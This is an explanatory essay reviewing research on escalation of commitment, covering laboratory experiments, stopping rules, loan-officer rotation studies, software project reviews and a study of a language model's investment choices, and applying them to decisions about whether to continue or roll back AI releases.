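In a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined the findings of more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent money and time on a project are more likely to escalate their commitment to it. But combining studies doesn't correct a flaw that many of them share, and a good number of experimenters had copied Staw's design, in which nobody could calculate the right answer.

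Some attempts to repeat Staw's result failed. Armstrong and colleagues obtained the original materials from Staw and changed the decision from research spending to advertising or product design. They tested 365 business students in four experiments, and all the students made the first choice themselves. Some saw results for five years and others for five quarters, in case people were waiting for their investment to pay off. The table compares the seven results with Staw's.

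| Decision | Period of results | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw) | Years | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, first experiment | Years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, second experiment | Years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, second experiment | Quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, third experiment | Years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
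| Advertising, third experiment | Quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design | Years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design | Quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

On average, students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Only two of the seven comparisons differed in the same direction as Staw's results, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most students gave sensible reasons, such as wanting to spread the money while the future was uncertain.

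This is good evidence against the idea that bad news regularly makes people spend more than good news would. It is weaker evidence on whether a release team would continue for too long. Because everyone in these experiments had made the first choice, Armstrong and colleagues didn't test whether a newcomer would have put in less. A team can also escalate without spending more in response to bad news, just by keeping the project going, as half the participants did with the valve.

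In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated Staw's original task more closely. They used only the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, where participants made the first choice and then received bad results. They found no escalation. Some participants cut their original division's funding, and others split the money about equally.

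Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested participants who were responsible for the first choice and participants who were not, with a sample about 50% larger than Staw's. Their Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. Unlike Staw, they did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, because they thought this would improve people's memory of the choice and distort the results. But writing a justification might also have strengthened people's commitment, and people who write launch proposals do something similar.

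More recently, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility. Its researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists one failed replication by Białek and colleagues and one mixed result from 2022.

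The effect of being responsible for a launch therefore looks unreliable, since it appears in some experiments and not in others. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary. This fits the valve study, where people who had merely liked the product also kept it going. Experiments more consistently find that many people continue a project when the figures in front of them favour stopping.

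### What a business case can show about a release team

Participants in most of these experiments lose nothing by being wrong. Real stakes might make people more careful, or might make it harder for them to abandon a failing launch.

Experiments with real consequences give some support to both guesses. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one with no downside. Even so, 23% kept their original ticket. The tendency to overvalue things one already owns explained only about a third of this. Białek and colleagues describe another experiment in which the same people showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse in a task where they had to act. People's choices in hypothetical stories may therefore be a poor guide even to their own behaviour.

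Most of the cases also leave out the people who watch and judge the decision. Umphres (2020) found, in experiments with 2,754 American adults, that observers rated people who kept going after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. If colleagues and investors react the same way, an executive who withdraws a product will look worse to them than one who continues, so continuing may be good for the executive's career even when it is bad for the company.

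Teams may make people more likely to continue a failing launch. Nickel and colleagues cite a study in which recommendations from a team made entrepreneurs more likely to persist with losing projects. In another study, with 66 teams in a business simulation, shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it, and people at a launch meeting are likely to share a good deal of hope.

These cases differ most from an AI release in who gets hurt, since in nearly all of them a bad decision loses the company money, whereas a faulty chatbot may harm its users while earning money for its developer. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong studied such a conflict with a role-play about Panalba, a dangerous drug already on the market. None of the 57 groups that played the standard version was willing to withdraw the drug, and 79% acted to prevent its removal. When Armstrong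 described this decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible.

The Panalba result is more alarming than anything in the investment experiments, but it isn't clear that it shows escalation of commitment. The experiment had no comparison group of people who took over the company after someone else had launched the drug. Such people might also have kept selling it, because it was profitable and they saw their job as protecting the company. For a release team, how people see their role may matter more than their attachment to an earlier choice.

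The percentages who kept the valve (52%) and the adhesive (64%) depend on the figures, wording and mixture of good and bad news that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often AI companies ignore warning signals. Business cases are more useful for showing that an influence can change a decision when the evidence stays the same. The research evidence for such an effect is reasonably good for early optimism and novelty, suggestive for a past mistake, and mixed for responsibility.

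### Language models as the decision makers

A company might ask a language model whether to continue, hoping to avoid these human failings. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on Staw's case and variations of it, in four studies with 6,500 trials in total.

In 2,000 trials, the model acted alone to divide the $20 million between the two divisions after receiving good or bad results. After bad results, it gave most of the money to the other division. When it had made the first choice itself, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million (23%) after bad results, compared with $14.41 million after good ones. When a predecessor had made the first choice, it gave the original division $5.18 million after bad results. Responsibility for the first choice therefore slightly reduced the amount the model gave to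 a failing division, the opposite of what Staw found in students.

In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never supported a plan to put more money into the original division after bad results. However, the paper treats the same score in some places as support for the vice-president's plan and in others as support for escalation, so it's hard to tell how good the advice was overall.

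In the third study, two models discussed the investment for three rounds after bad results, in 500 trials. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one model was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% (249 of 251) when they were equals. If this is right, asking a second model to check the first could make escalation more likely. But the published averages are inconsistent. The mean share of money for the consumer division is given as 46.2% in one group, 99.2% in the other, and 48.7% overall. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the overall mean should be about 73%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, so the near-universal escalation needs checking against the raw data before anyone relies on it.

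For the last 2,000 trials, Barkett and colleagues had the model play a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years and held stock options tied to it. The executive also feared for their job, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. That division was declining while the other was gaining ground. The model gave the declining division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and roughly 60% or more in 97% of trials.

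This shows that a prompt can push the model towards a failing project, but not which part of the prompt did it. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version with the same figures and a character without these troubles, and they compared the results only with an even split. The model may have been following what looked like an instruction to act like a desperate executive. Barkett and colleagues also warn that results from a single model may not apply to other or later models.

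A launch team would probably write the prompt itself, and its attachment to the project could influence the model's advice. For example, the team might describe the release as the product of two years' work and the key to the company's future. A simple check would be to give the model the same test results and complaints twice, once with the team's account of the project and once without it, and see whether the advice changes.

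## Experiments on preset stopping rules, time limits and new decision makers

Experiments on remedies for escalation have given conflicting results. In some, a limit set in advance made people stop sooner; in others, it made little difference; and in one study, it made them more likely to continue.

### Minimum targets and other decision aids

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies directly and found that three worked best: setting a minimum target in advance, on the understanding that missing it would lead to a change of policy; making a bad result less threatening to the decision maker; and judging decision makers by how well they had decided, regardless of the outcome.

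FORRT's database entry *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the finding about judging the decision, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. Their first experiment followed the original materials as closely as possible and did not reproduce the effect, so they ran a second with a stronger version of the treatment. The database records the replication as a failure. They did not test minimum targets, so their result is not evidence for or against that finding.

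Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) got a less encouraging result for limits that people set themselves. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, they gave senior executives a failing product launch and tested five decision aids. Better information did little to make the executives stop, partly because they distorted what they read. Asking them at the launch to write their own stopping rule also did little. Biyalogorsky and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 1997 study, later noted that some executives ignored the rule they had written.

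Two of the aids worked much better. In one, the executives committed at launch to a stopping rule that the researchers had already set. In the other, a new person decided whether to continue. Bringing in a new decision maker worked slightly better than the preset rule, but neither removed the bias completely.

A self-set rule can fail because the person who set it made it too lenient or later broke it. Optimism that leads someone to approve a launch might also lead them to set a low minimum, which a rule imposed by someone else would avoid. If people set sensible limits and then break them, the company needs a way to enforce the limits, whoever wrote them. The executives who ignored their own rules had this second problem, though others may have set rules that were too lenient.

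### A limit that made people more likely to continue

In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) tested an imposed rule and a new decision maker together, using a version of the Quality Valve Company case. The participants were 128 MBA students with an average of 8.6 years' work experience. Some played the product manager, who decided whether to launch the valve and then ran the product for two years. The others took over after someone else had launched the valve and run it for two years. Liang left out the 5 product managers who chose not to launch.

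The company had forecast a market share of about 40% by the end of the first year. The valve's share reached 25.25%, then fell to 23.75% in the second year because a few small competitors cut their prices. Staying in the market was now worth an expected $257,183, while cashing out was worth $669,466. About half the students had also read that the valve's market share must be at least 25%.

The valve had clearly missed this minimum, but 72.6% of the students with the rule continued, compared with 50.8% of those without it. Each decision to continue lost the company about $412,000 in expected value, based on the case's figures, so the rule made the average decision about $90,000 worse.

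Liang then ran a harsher version with 129 students. Students given the rule read that the company should end the project if the valve's share fell below the 10% minimum. The share was 11% in the first year and 9.5% in the second. Continuing was worth $150,746, while cashing out was again worth $669,466. This time 60% of those with the rule continued, compared with 42.9% of those without it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

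| Who decided | Stopping rule | Continued: minimum 25%, result 23.75% | Continued: minimum 10%, result 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the valve | Yes | 76.7% | 65% |
| The person who launched the valve | No | 66.7% | 60% |
| A new decision maker | Yes | 68.8% | 56% |
| A new decision maker | No | 35.5% | 25% |

The rule's effect was mostly on the new decision makers, who were about twice as likely to continue when they had the rule. Among people who had launched the valve, the rule made no statistically significant difference in either experiment. These results don't establish that the rule affects new decision makers more, because Liang did not test the difference between the two groups, and that difference could be due to chance even with both experiments combined.

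The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. When Liang pooled the two experiments, the rule multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.5 (p < 0.01). However, the percentages and test statistics for the harsher version fit a sample of 94 students, not the 121 that should have remained after the exclusions. Liang doesn't explain the difference.

Liang's explanation is that the limit became a goal. In the 1930s the psychologist Clark Hull found that rats ran faster as they got closer to food, and later researchers found that people also try harder as they approach a goal, a pattern psychologists call the goal gradient. Ting (2009) found the same pattern in escalation, even after controlling for sunk costs. A student without the rule would compare the valve's 23.75% with the forecast of 40% and see a shortfall of more than 16 percentage points. A student with the rule would compare it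 with 25% and see a shortfall of only 1.25 points, which feels within reach.

The students' ratings fit this account. Asked to rate how bad the valve's performance was on a nine-point scale, new decision makers with the 25% rule averaged 4.64, and those without it averaged 5.44. Those with the rule also rated the company's objective as more attainable, at 5.57 against 4.53. But the rule may have changed what they took "the objective" to be. If they were thinking of 25% and the others of 40%, they were right to call theirs more attainable. They might also have inferred that a company with a minimum of 25% would be fairly content with 23.75%. That would explain their choices even if being close to a goal had no special effect on them, although the cash figures should still have led them to stop.

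Liang did not vary how far the valve fell short within either experiment. It missed the minimum by 1.25 points in one and by 0.5 in the other, so neither tested the interpretation that a narrow miss was responsible. Comparing these results with a valve at 15% and a minimum of 25% would have been informative. The rule was also easy to break because the students were in a classroom, had no money at stake and did not have to ask anyone for an exception.

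The level of the limit was also a problem. A well-placed limit sits where continuing and stopping are about equally good, so continuing after a narrow miss does little damage. Here cashing out was worth 2.6 times as much as staying, and another 1.25 points of market share would hardly have closed that gap. A valve with a 26% share would have passed the company's rule but probably still have been worth dropping. Launch teams could make the same mistake if they choose a limit they are confident of meeting without working out where the harm from continuing begins to exceed the loss from stopping.

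### Spending limits and time limits

A limit can also make people stop too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people set a mental budget for a type of expense and track their spending against it. Heath's laboratory study with real money supported the idea that they stop when the budget runs out. According to Fennema's (2008) summary, students sometimes stopped investing even though the future benefits were larger than the future costs.

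In the earlier example of the unfinished feature, a manager who had budgeted $10 million might stop once that was spent, even though another $2 million would earn the company $3 million. This is also a sunk-cost mistake, but the opposite of escalation.

Heath expected people to escalate when they had not set a budget or when their expenses were hard to track. Harm to a chatbot's users is much harder to track than money, because the company may learn of it through scattered complaints over several months. A limit on total harm may therefore be less effective than these spending experiments suggest, even if a team intends to keep to it.

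Several experimenters have found that people invest less if they first set themselves a limit. In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike cite a 1979 experiment by Brockner, Shaw and Rubin as an early example, along with Simonson and Staw's minimum targets. Hafenbrädl and Woike suspected that such limits would fail in a heated competition, and tested this with a dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a sum of money but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Someone who has bid 9.50 francs for a 10-franc prize and is then outbid will lose 9.50 francs by stopping, so a bid of 10.50 can look attractive. The other bidder then faces the same choice.

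In the first experiment, students bid in groups of four for 10 Swiss francs (about $10.50). Without any remedy, bidding passed 10 francs in six of the seven groups, and even the winners lost an average of 4.64 francs. Management experience did little to prevent overbidding. When 28 executives played the game, bidding passed 10 francs in four of their seven groups.

Hafenbrädl and Woike asked another 28 students to imagine how the auction might go and set themselves a maximum bid. The screen displayed this limit throughout the auction and showed a red warning when a student bid above it, but the software still accepted the bid. Eleven of the 28 students went over their limit. Bidding passed 10 francs in five of the seven groups, and in one it reached 111 francs.

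They repeated the test online with a prize of 50 cents and a computer as the opponent. Of the people who had set a limit, 73% exceeded it. The highest bids averaged 55.5 cents among people with a limit and 64.6 cents among those without one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. After a larger experiment with 1,001 participants, Hafenbrädl and Woike concluded that self-set limits do not prevent this kind of escalation.

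The 73% figure overstates how reckless the participants were. Only 39% of those with a limit bid more than the 50-cent prize, which means many of the limits must have been well below its value. Someone who planned to stop at 20 cents but bid 24 had exceeded their limit but had not yet overpaid.

Hafenbrädl and Woike think the limits failed because calm people can't foresee how much they will want to win once the competition starts. When they feel that desire, a plan made beforehand no longer seems relevant. They also suggest that a limit might make the auction feel safer and so encourage people to keep bidding. The online experiment somewhat supports the first explanation, since people who reported more excitement and enthusiasm also bid more. But they reported these feelings after the auction, so how it went could have caused them.

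Thinking harder about the danger in advance didn't help either. Some online participants first had to say what they would do if they had bid 48 cents and their opponent then bid 50, the point at which the auction becomes a trap. They still escalated about as much as everyone else.

Evidence of other people's results was more effective. Hafenbrädl and Woike showed 28 students the bids and losses from the seven earlier groups, in which only one of the leading bidders had made money. Bidding then passed 10 francs in only one of seven groups, and the winners gained an average of 2.89 francs. Students also bid much less when they played the dollar auction a second time. A release team might learn more from a record of past launches that went wrong, including the losses, than from discussing what could go wrong with its own.

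AI companies racing to release similar products face some of the same pressure, because a company can't recover its development costs if a rival releases first. The auction is harsher than most markets, though, because the second-highest bidder gets nothing, while a company that comes second with a good model can usually still sell it.

There is less evidence about time limits. In some laboratory games, a limit on spending is also a limit on waiting. Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980), in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, had participants pay for each tick of a counter while they waited for a possible cash award, and they could quit at any time. A company rule that a trial must end on 1 March unless someone makes a case for extending it differs from a limit in this game because it makes stopping the default, whereas participants kept paying unless they chose to quit.

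A scheduled review ensures that somebody looks at the evidence, but the valve experiments suggest that this won't be enough to make people act on it. All the participants reviewed the product after two years, with new figures and a clear choice between continuing and stopping, and about half of Liang's students without a stopping rule still continued.

### When a new decision maker helps

Without a stopping rule, Liang's new decision makers did much better than the people who had launched the valve. Across both versions of the case, about 31% of the new decision makers continued with the valve, compared with about 64% of those who had launched it. Boulding and colleagues likewise found that a new decision maker was the most effective of their five aids. Dunegan found conditional support for the same remedy in a working organisation.

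The 31% also shows how much a new decision maker can be expected to achieve. These students had no earlier choice to defend, so they must have continued for some other reason, such as a willingness to take risks or a belief that the valve would recover. If such reasons were equally common among the launchers, nearly half of the launchers' decisions to continue had nothing to do with having launched the product, and replacing the decision maker would not have prevented them.

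Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone who has no earlier beliefs about the product, as well as no part in approving its launch. At a small AI company, this could rule out most of the senior staff, who will have watched demonstrations of a major model for months before its release.

In one set of experiments, however, keeping the original decision maker worked better. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the project from the start as a real option, leaving open the decision to continue. People who had assessed the project in this form and then received bad news about a key event saw the news as more negative and more important than new decision makers did. They were therefore less likely to continue with the failing project, the reverse of the usual result.

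In the 2006 valve study, which Boulding and Staelin also worked on, participants tended instead to play down the importance of whichever factor disappointed them. The way a company first presents a project may explain the difference. A conventional proposal gives people a forecast to believe in, while a proposal in the form of an option draws their attention to what could happen next and reminds them that they can still get out. When the bad event occurs, those who saw the option proposal already know why it matters, whereas a newcomer has to work this out from a report.

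In the conventional proposal for an AI release, a manager might predict that a new voice feature will increase daily use by 5%. In the alternative, the manager might propose a trial with 2% of users, then a decision based mainly on how many of them report distressing conversations. If the 2017 result carries over, the person who wrote the second proposal could be a good judge of whether to continue. But the result concerns people who had thought of the project as an option from the beginning, so it gives no such advantage to a team that starts calling its release an option after launch, once the numbers have turned bad.

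### Why limits work in some experiments and fail in others

The results differ partly because of who set the limit. Self-set limits did little for the executives in 1997 or the bidders in the auction, and the executives did better with a rule set by someone else. But this pattern doesn't always hold, because Simonson and Staw found that minimum targets people set for themselves in advance helped, and Liang's students continued despite a minimum the company had imposed.

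Liang's rule also required less commitment than the one that worked in 1997. Boulding and colleagues had executives commit to the fixed rule when they launched the product. Liang's students were only told about a minimum, and the new decision makers among them had not taken part in the launch, when they might have agreed to it. They could easily treat the minimum as just another fact about the company. Liang recommends training new decision makers to feel committed to any stopping rule they inherit. It might be simpler to have them agree to the rule before they see the results.

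A small breach of a limit may be especially easy to excuse. Suppose a team has agreed to roll back a new version if its error rate is two percentage points above the old one's, and the measured gap is 2.1 points. Someone will probably say that the extra 0.1 is noise, and they may be right. But a measured gap of 1.9 points could also be too low because of noise, and nobody is likely to propose a rollback for that reason. If a team makes allowances in only one direction, its real limit is higher than the one it wrote down. It can avoid this by deciding beforehand how to treat measurement error and then applying that rule to whatever gap it measures.

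In Liang's experiments, combining a stopping rule with a new decision maker worked worse than bringing in a new decision maker without a rule, and was not clearly better than leaving the launcher in charge. The rule led newcomers to make a flattering comparison that they would not otherwise have made. Liang suggests directing their attention back to the original goal. In practice, a company would give the new decision maker the launch forecast and an estimate of what stopping is worth, alongside the limit.

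Participants could override every limit in Liang's experiments and the auctions. The results therefore show how people treat a rule they can break, and give little evidence about rules that take effect automatically. In the first auction experiment, 24 of the 28 students with a limit had set it at 10 francs or less. If the software had enforced those limits, at most 4 students could have bid more than the prize was worth, whereas 9 actually did.

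People might choose looser limits if they knew they could not break them, and a company can always let someone grant exceptions. If limits were enforced, people would then argue when the team sets the limit or asks for a waiver. That could still be an improvement, because a team that needs a waiver has to persuade someone else.

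## Field studies of loans, product projects and software releases

Participants in the valve experiments could ignore the minimum market share, but they couldn't change the figures they were given. In a real company, the people running a project often supply the figures themselves. Bank lending shows what difference this makes, because the loan officer who arranged a loan usually also has to report whether the borrower is getting into trouble, and the bank records both the reports and how the loan turned out.

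### Lenders who avoided the trigger

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined commercial lending decisions at an organisation that tried to reduce escalation by monitoring its lenders more closely and changing who made the decisions. Both measures reduced escalation, which supports the laboratory findings on new decision makers in a setting where real loans and careers were at stake.

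As a side effect of the measures, some lenders facing intervention from above resisted recording that a borrower had become riskier and increased their commitment to that borrower. McNamara and colleagues call this "intervention avoidance".

An invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose 100 borrowers get into trouble, and the bank loses 10 units on each if the original lender carries on but only 6 if the bank intervenes. Intervening every time would cut the total loss from 1,000 units to 600. Now suppose lenders hide the trouble at 40 of these borrowers and lend them more to keep them afloat, so the bank loses 12 units on each. The total loss is then 840 units, and the policy saves only 160 units instead of 400. If lenders hid more than two-thirds of the cases, the bank would be better off without the policy.

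An AI company could create the same problem by requiring a rollback whenever staff rate an incident as "severe". Staff would then have a reason to rate a borderline incident as "moderate", especially if they had worked on the release. The company would record fewer severe incidents, and the rule might look successful.

### Handing over on a fixed date

If a handover depends only on the calendar, staff can't avoid it by changing a rating. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examines a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy recommended that no officer handle the same borrower for more than three years. Every month, officers rated each borrower's risk from 1 (lowest) to 5. The data covered 1,248 firms and 100 officers. The researchers compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms to tell whether a firm had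 become riskier or its officer had become more candid.

During a loan officer's first two years with a firm, the officer's ratings of it became more optimistic than those of other banks and worse at predicting default. In the third year, when a handover to another officer was likely, the optimism disappeared. After allowing for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, but at the end of the third year they were 28 percentage points more likely to.

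The ratings also improved for firms that the bank did not reassign that year, so the prospect of a handover was enough to improve them. A separate rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment history, showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves probably had not changed.

Loan officers had good reason to hide bad news. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The harm to their careers was two to four times as great if a successor exposed the problem instead. A new officer who downgraded a firm in the first six months suffered no such harm.

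Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which a bad loan reflects on two of an officer's skills, setting good terms and noticing trouble. In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all officers are skilled. Their loans turn out well 80% of the time, and they notice 75% of their bad loans. For unskilled officers, the figures are 20% and 25%. The bank knows these figures and assumes that an officer who reports nothing has noticed nothing.

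At first, the bank puts the chance that an officer is skilled at 50%. If the officer reports a bad loan, the estimate falls to 43%, because making the loan hurts the officer's reputation more than spotting the problem helps it. If the officer stays silent and nobody else checks, the estimate is about 52%, so silence is better for the officer's career. But when a successor has an even chance of finding the problem, silence leads to an estimate of 8% if it is found and 62% if not. That averages 35%, so the officer does better by reporting the loan.

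These officers' ratings became accurate when a successor might expose them, which suggests that they had known about their borrowers' trouble and kept quiet, rather than deceived themselves. They may instead have begun to look harder in the third year, but the bank required them to collect financial information every month anyway. If they did know, the problem was their incentives rather than their judgement.

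This is better evidence for a time limit than the laboratory games provide, though the limit applied to the officer's assignment, not the loan. A weakness of the limit is that officers withheld bad news until their assignments were nearly over. A three-year limit would also be far too long for a chatbot that millions of people use. A company could hand a new feature's incident reports to another team after a month, whatever the reports showed, and tell the first team in advance.

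Frequent handovers have drawbacks too. The first officer's knowledge of the borrower may be lost, and *Costs of Job Rotation* uses loan data to show that rotation can hinder performance. When nobody can verify the information about a loan, the bank can't tell whether to blame the officer or the successor, so both have less reason to work hard. A team that takes over a release could likewise blame the previous team for the next failure, unless the company has kept good records of what the previous team knew.

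### Outside approval and inspection

Another remedy is to require approval from a department with no stake in the deal. Tobias Berg, an economist at Bonn University, studied a bank where risk managers had to approve any loan that looked risky on measurable information. The bank used a sharp threshold and changed it during the study, so Berg could compare loans just above and below it and see what happened when it moved. Involving risk managers reduced default rates by more than 50%.

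Loans on either side of a sharp threshold are probably much alike, so this is fairly strong evidence that the approval step caused the improvement. But the default rate counts only one kind of mistake. A department that turned down nearly every loan would also have few defaults, but it would lose the profit on many good borrowers. The risk managers also decided before the bank had lent any money, much as a blocking evaluation comes before a launch, so the result is weaker evidence about stopping something already under way.

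Inspectors can check loans that a bank has already made. In *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025) used regulators' records of large US loans shared by several banks. Each loan had one of five ratings, from "pass" to "loss". On average, the ratings worsened by 0.07 of a category a year, equivalent to one loan in 14 dropping a category each year. Accurate ratings should not drift predictably, so the researchers infer that the first ratings were too favourable. The drift was stronger for weaker borrowers and for those that had used more of their available credit. Downgrading heavily used loans would have forced banks to set aside more money for losses.

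From 2007 to 2015, regulators inspected some loans because of particular concerns and others at random, with odds that depended on features such as the loan's size and previous rating. Banks submitted their own ratings before they knew which loans regulators would inspect. Gaul and colleagues estimate that inspections made the ratings 41.8% more timely, through downgrades. Afterwards, banks also revised their ratings of uninspected loans in the same sector, apparently because they had learned something about the sector. All four researchers worked for agencies that take part in these inspections, but the random selection makes the result easier to trust.

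An AI company could copy this by having outsiders review a random sample of incident reports. Staff wouldn't know which of their ratings the outsiders would check, so understating an incident's seriousness would be risky. The company would also learn how often staff had done so, which it can't learn from the cases they chose to escalate to management.

### New executives and old loans

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years to test the effect of replacing senior executives. They found that turnover among these executives predicted how much a bank set aside for loan losses. New executives may have been more willing to admit that their predecessors' loans had gone bad. But trouble with loans can also cause executives to leave, in which case the bank might have set aside the same amount under the old management.

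Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Retirement dates don't depend on how the loans are doing. Incoming chief executives still set aside more money for future defaults and also reduced lending.

This makes it more likely that new leadership caused the change, but not that the old leaders had escalated their commitment. The banking practice that most resembles escalation is "evergreening", in which a bank keeps lending to a struggling borrower so that its old loan does not go bad. Sarkar found that evergreening could not explain the results. New chief executives may instead have wanted to report losses early so that they could blame the previous management and make their own later results look better. A new leader at an AI company could have the same motive for withdrawing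 a predecessor's product.

### A test inside an engineering firm

*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested the separation of initial from later responsibility with 123 employees of an international engineering firm. The firm's managers helped write a realistic case, although no real money was at stake. In the case, the company had authorised $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Employees could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything, which meant an expected loss of $80,000.

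Half the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. In each group, some read that the decision had shown good judgement, and others read that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster.

| Who had authorised the spending | Feedback on that decision | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | Favourable | 21 of 31 (68%) |
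| The employee | Critical | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | Favourable | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| A predecessor | Critical | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the employees who were responsible for the spending continued, compared with 45% of the others. People who had heard that their decision was sound were more likely to continue than new decision makers, who were more likely to continue than people who had heard that their decision was a disaster. The reassurance was meant to make stopping easier, as in Simonson and Staw's later work on less threatening results, but it made people less likely to stop.

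The reason is unclear, because the researchers changed the wording of the choices along with the feedback. Employees who received favourable feedback could "save" the remaining $40,000, while the others had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. The wording may have affected the employees' choices as much as the feedback did.

Dunegan and colleagues suggest keeping the original decision makers and presenting disappointing results negatively. This may be bad advice for a company that depends on those people for information. Everyone in the experiment received accurate facts about the sale, but the loan officers in Argentina could withhold facts that would hurt them. Harsh feedback might make a manager more willing to stop a failing release, but it might also lead engineers to report fewer problems.

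### How often software projects escalate

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, estimated that between 30% and 40% of information systems projects show some escalation. They defined escalation as continuing to fund a troubled project that the respondent thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected. They sent their survey to 2,231 auditors and other specialists in the control of information systems, and 579 (26%) replied. Respondents estimated how common escalation was among their last five projects, over their careers and in the industry as a whole.

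An auditor is close to a competent outsider who can judge whether continuing was reasonable, and usually has less to lose than the project's manager. But the respondents judged from memory, and some already knew how the project had ended. Organisations may also send auditors to troubled projects more often than to others. The estimate therefore measures how often informed observers disagreed with a decision to continue, and some of those decisions may have been right.

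Keil and colleagues give the example of a child-support system that California commissioned in 1992. The contract was worth $75.5 million, and the contractor was due to finish by September 1995. Despite cost overruns and political disputes, the state continued until November 1997, when its chief information officer cancelled the project. By then the state had spent $100 million directly, and estimates of the final cost went as high as $345 million.

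They describe two ways in which bad news can fail to stop a project. In the "mum effect", employees hide it from their superiors. In the "deaf effect", the superiors hear it and ignore or discount it. A stopping rule might help with the deaf effect, since it specifies what they should do. It does nothing about the mum effect and, as the bank study showed, could make it worse.

The researchers also compared escalated projects with projects that had gone smoothly, and found that the escalated ones had much worse results. The attitude that most clearly set them apart was a belief that the work was nearly done, which auditors recognised in remarks such as "we have come too far to quit now". A statistical model based on this completion effect correctly classified over 70% of the projects in both groups.

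The comparison can't show that continuing caused the worse results, because the escalated projects were troubled to begin with and the others were not. It may also overstate the completion effect. On a smooth project, nobody needs to argue that the team has come too far to quit, so that argument could be a sign of trouble rather than a cause of persistence. It would have been better to compare the escalated projects with troubled projects that managers stopped.

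### Review gates that rarely close

Many companies divide product development into stages separated by reviews called gates. At each gate, managers compare the project with its business case (a forecast of its costs and income) and decide whether to pay for the next stage. The system ought to work like a series of stopping rules, with little money at risk in the early stages.

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, found three ways in which projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson could still get through the review gates. Early on, the future was so uncertain that reviewers had little evidence to disprove a business case. Later the evidence was better, but people had become more interested in finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. When somebody revised a case downwards, the project appeared less likely to be stopped, because the revision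 drew more of the organisation's attention to it. Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns in data from a second company.

The last finding is surprising, since a worse forecast should make a project easier to stop. Attention from senior managers could bring extra money or help, or make the project too prominent to drop quietly. But people may revise a business case only when they think the project is worth saving. The revision would then be a sign of the project's strengths and would not itself have protected it.

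A review gate also needs written criteria for stopping a project. Sarangee and colleagues, who studied how high-technology companies withdraw from failing products, reported in 2014 that none of the teams they studied used stopping rules. If this is typical, many reviewers consider only whether the project still looks promising, and by the time of the review someone has usually prepared a plan to make it look that way again. The "death row" that managers described to Adner and Levinthal shows that a project may continue even after a formal decision to end it.

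Closing gates more often would also have drawbacks. *Get fat fast* raises the question of whether these reviews also eliminate projects that would have succeeded, particularly where teams tend to underestimate the work at first. Such a project will look late and expensive at its first review even if the product is good. A company that punished every early overrun would lose some of these projects and encourage the remaining teams to pad their estimates.

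### Automatic limits on software releases

Software operations come closest to having the enforced limits that the auction and valve experiments lacked. Engineers can write a limit into the release system, which then applies it without approval from the person who launched the new version.

Before the release, the team chooses a few measures, such as the share of requests that fail and how long users wait for a reply, and sets a limit for each. During the canary stage, the release system compares servers running the new version with an equal number running the old one.

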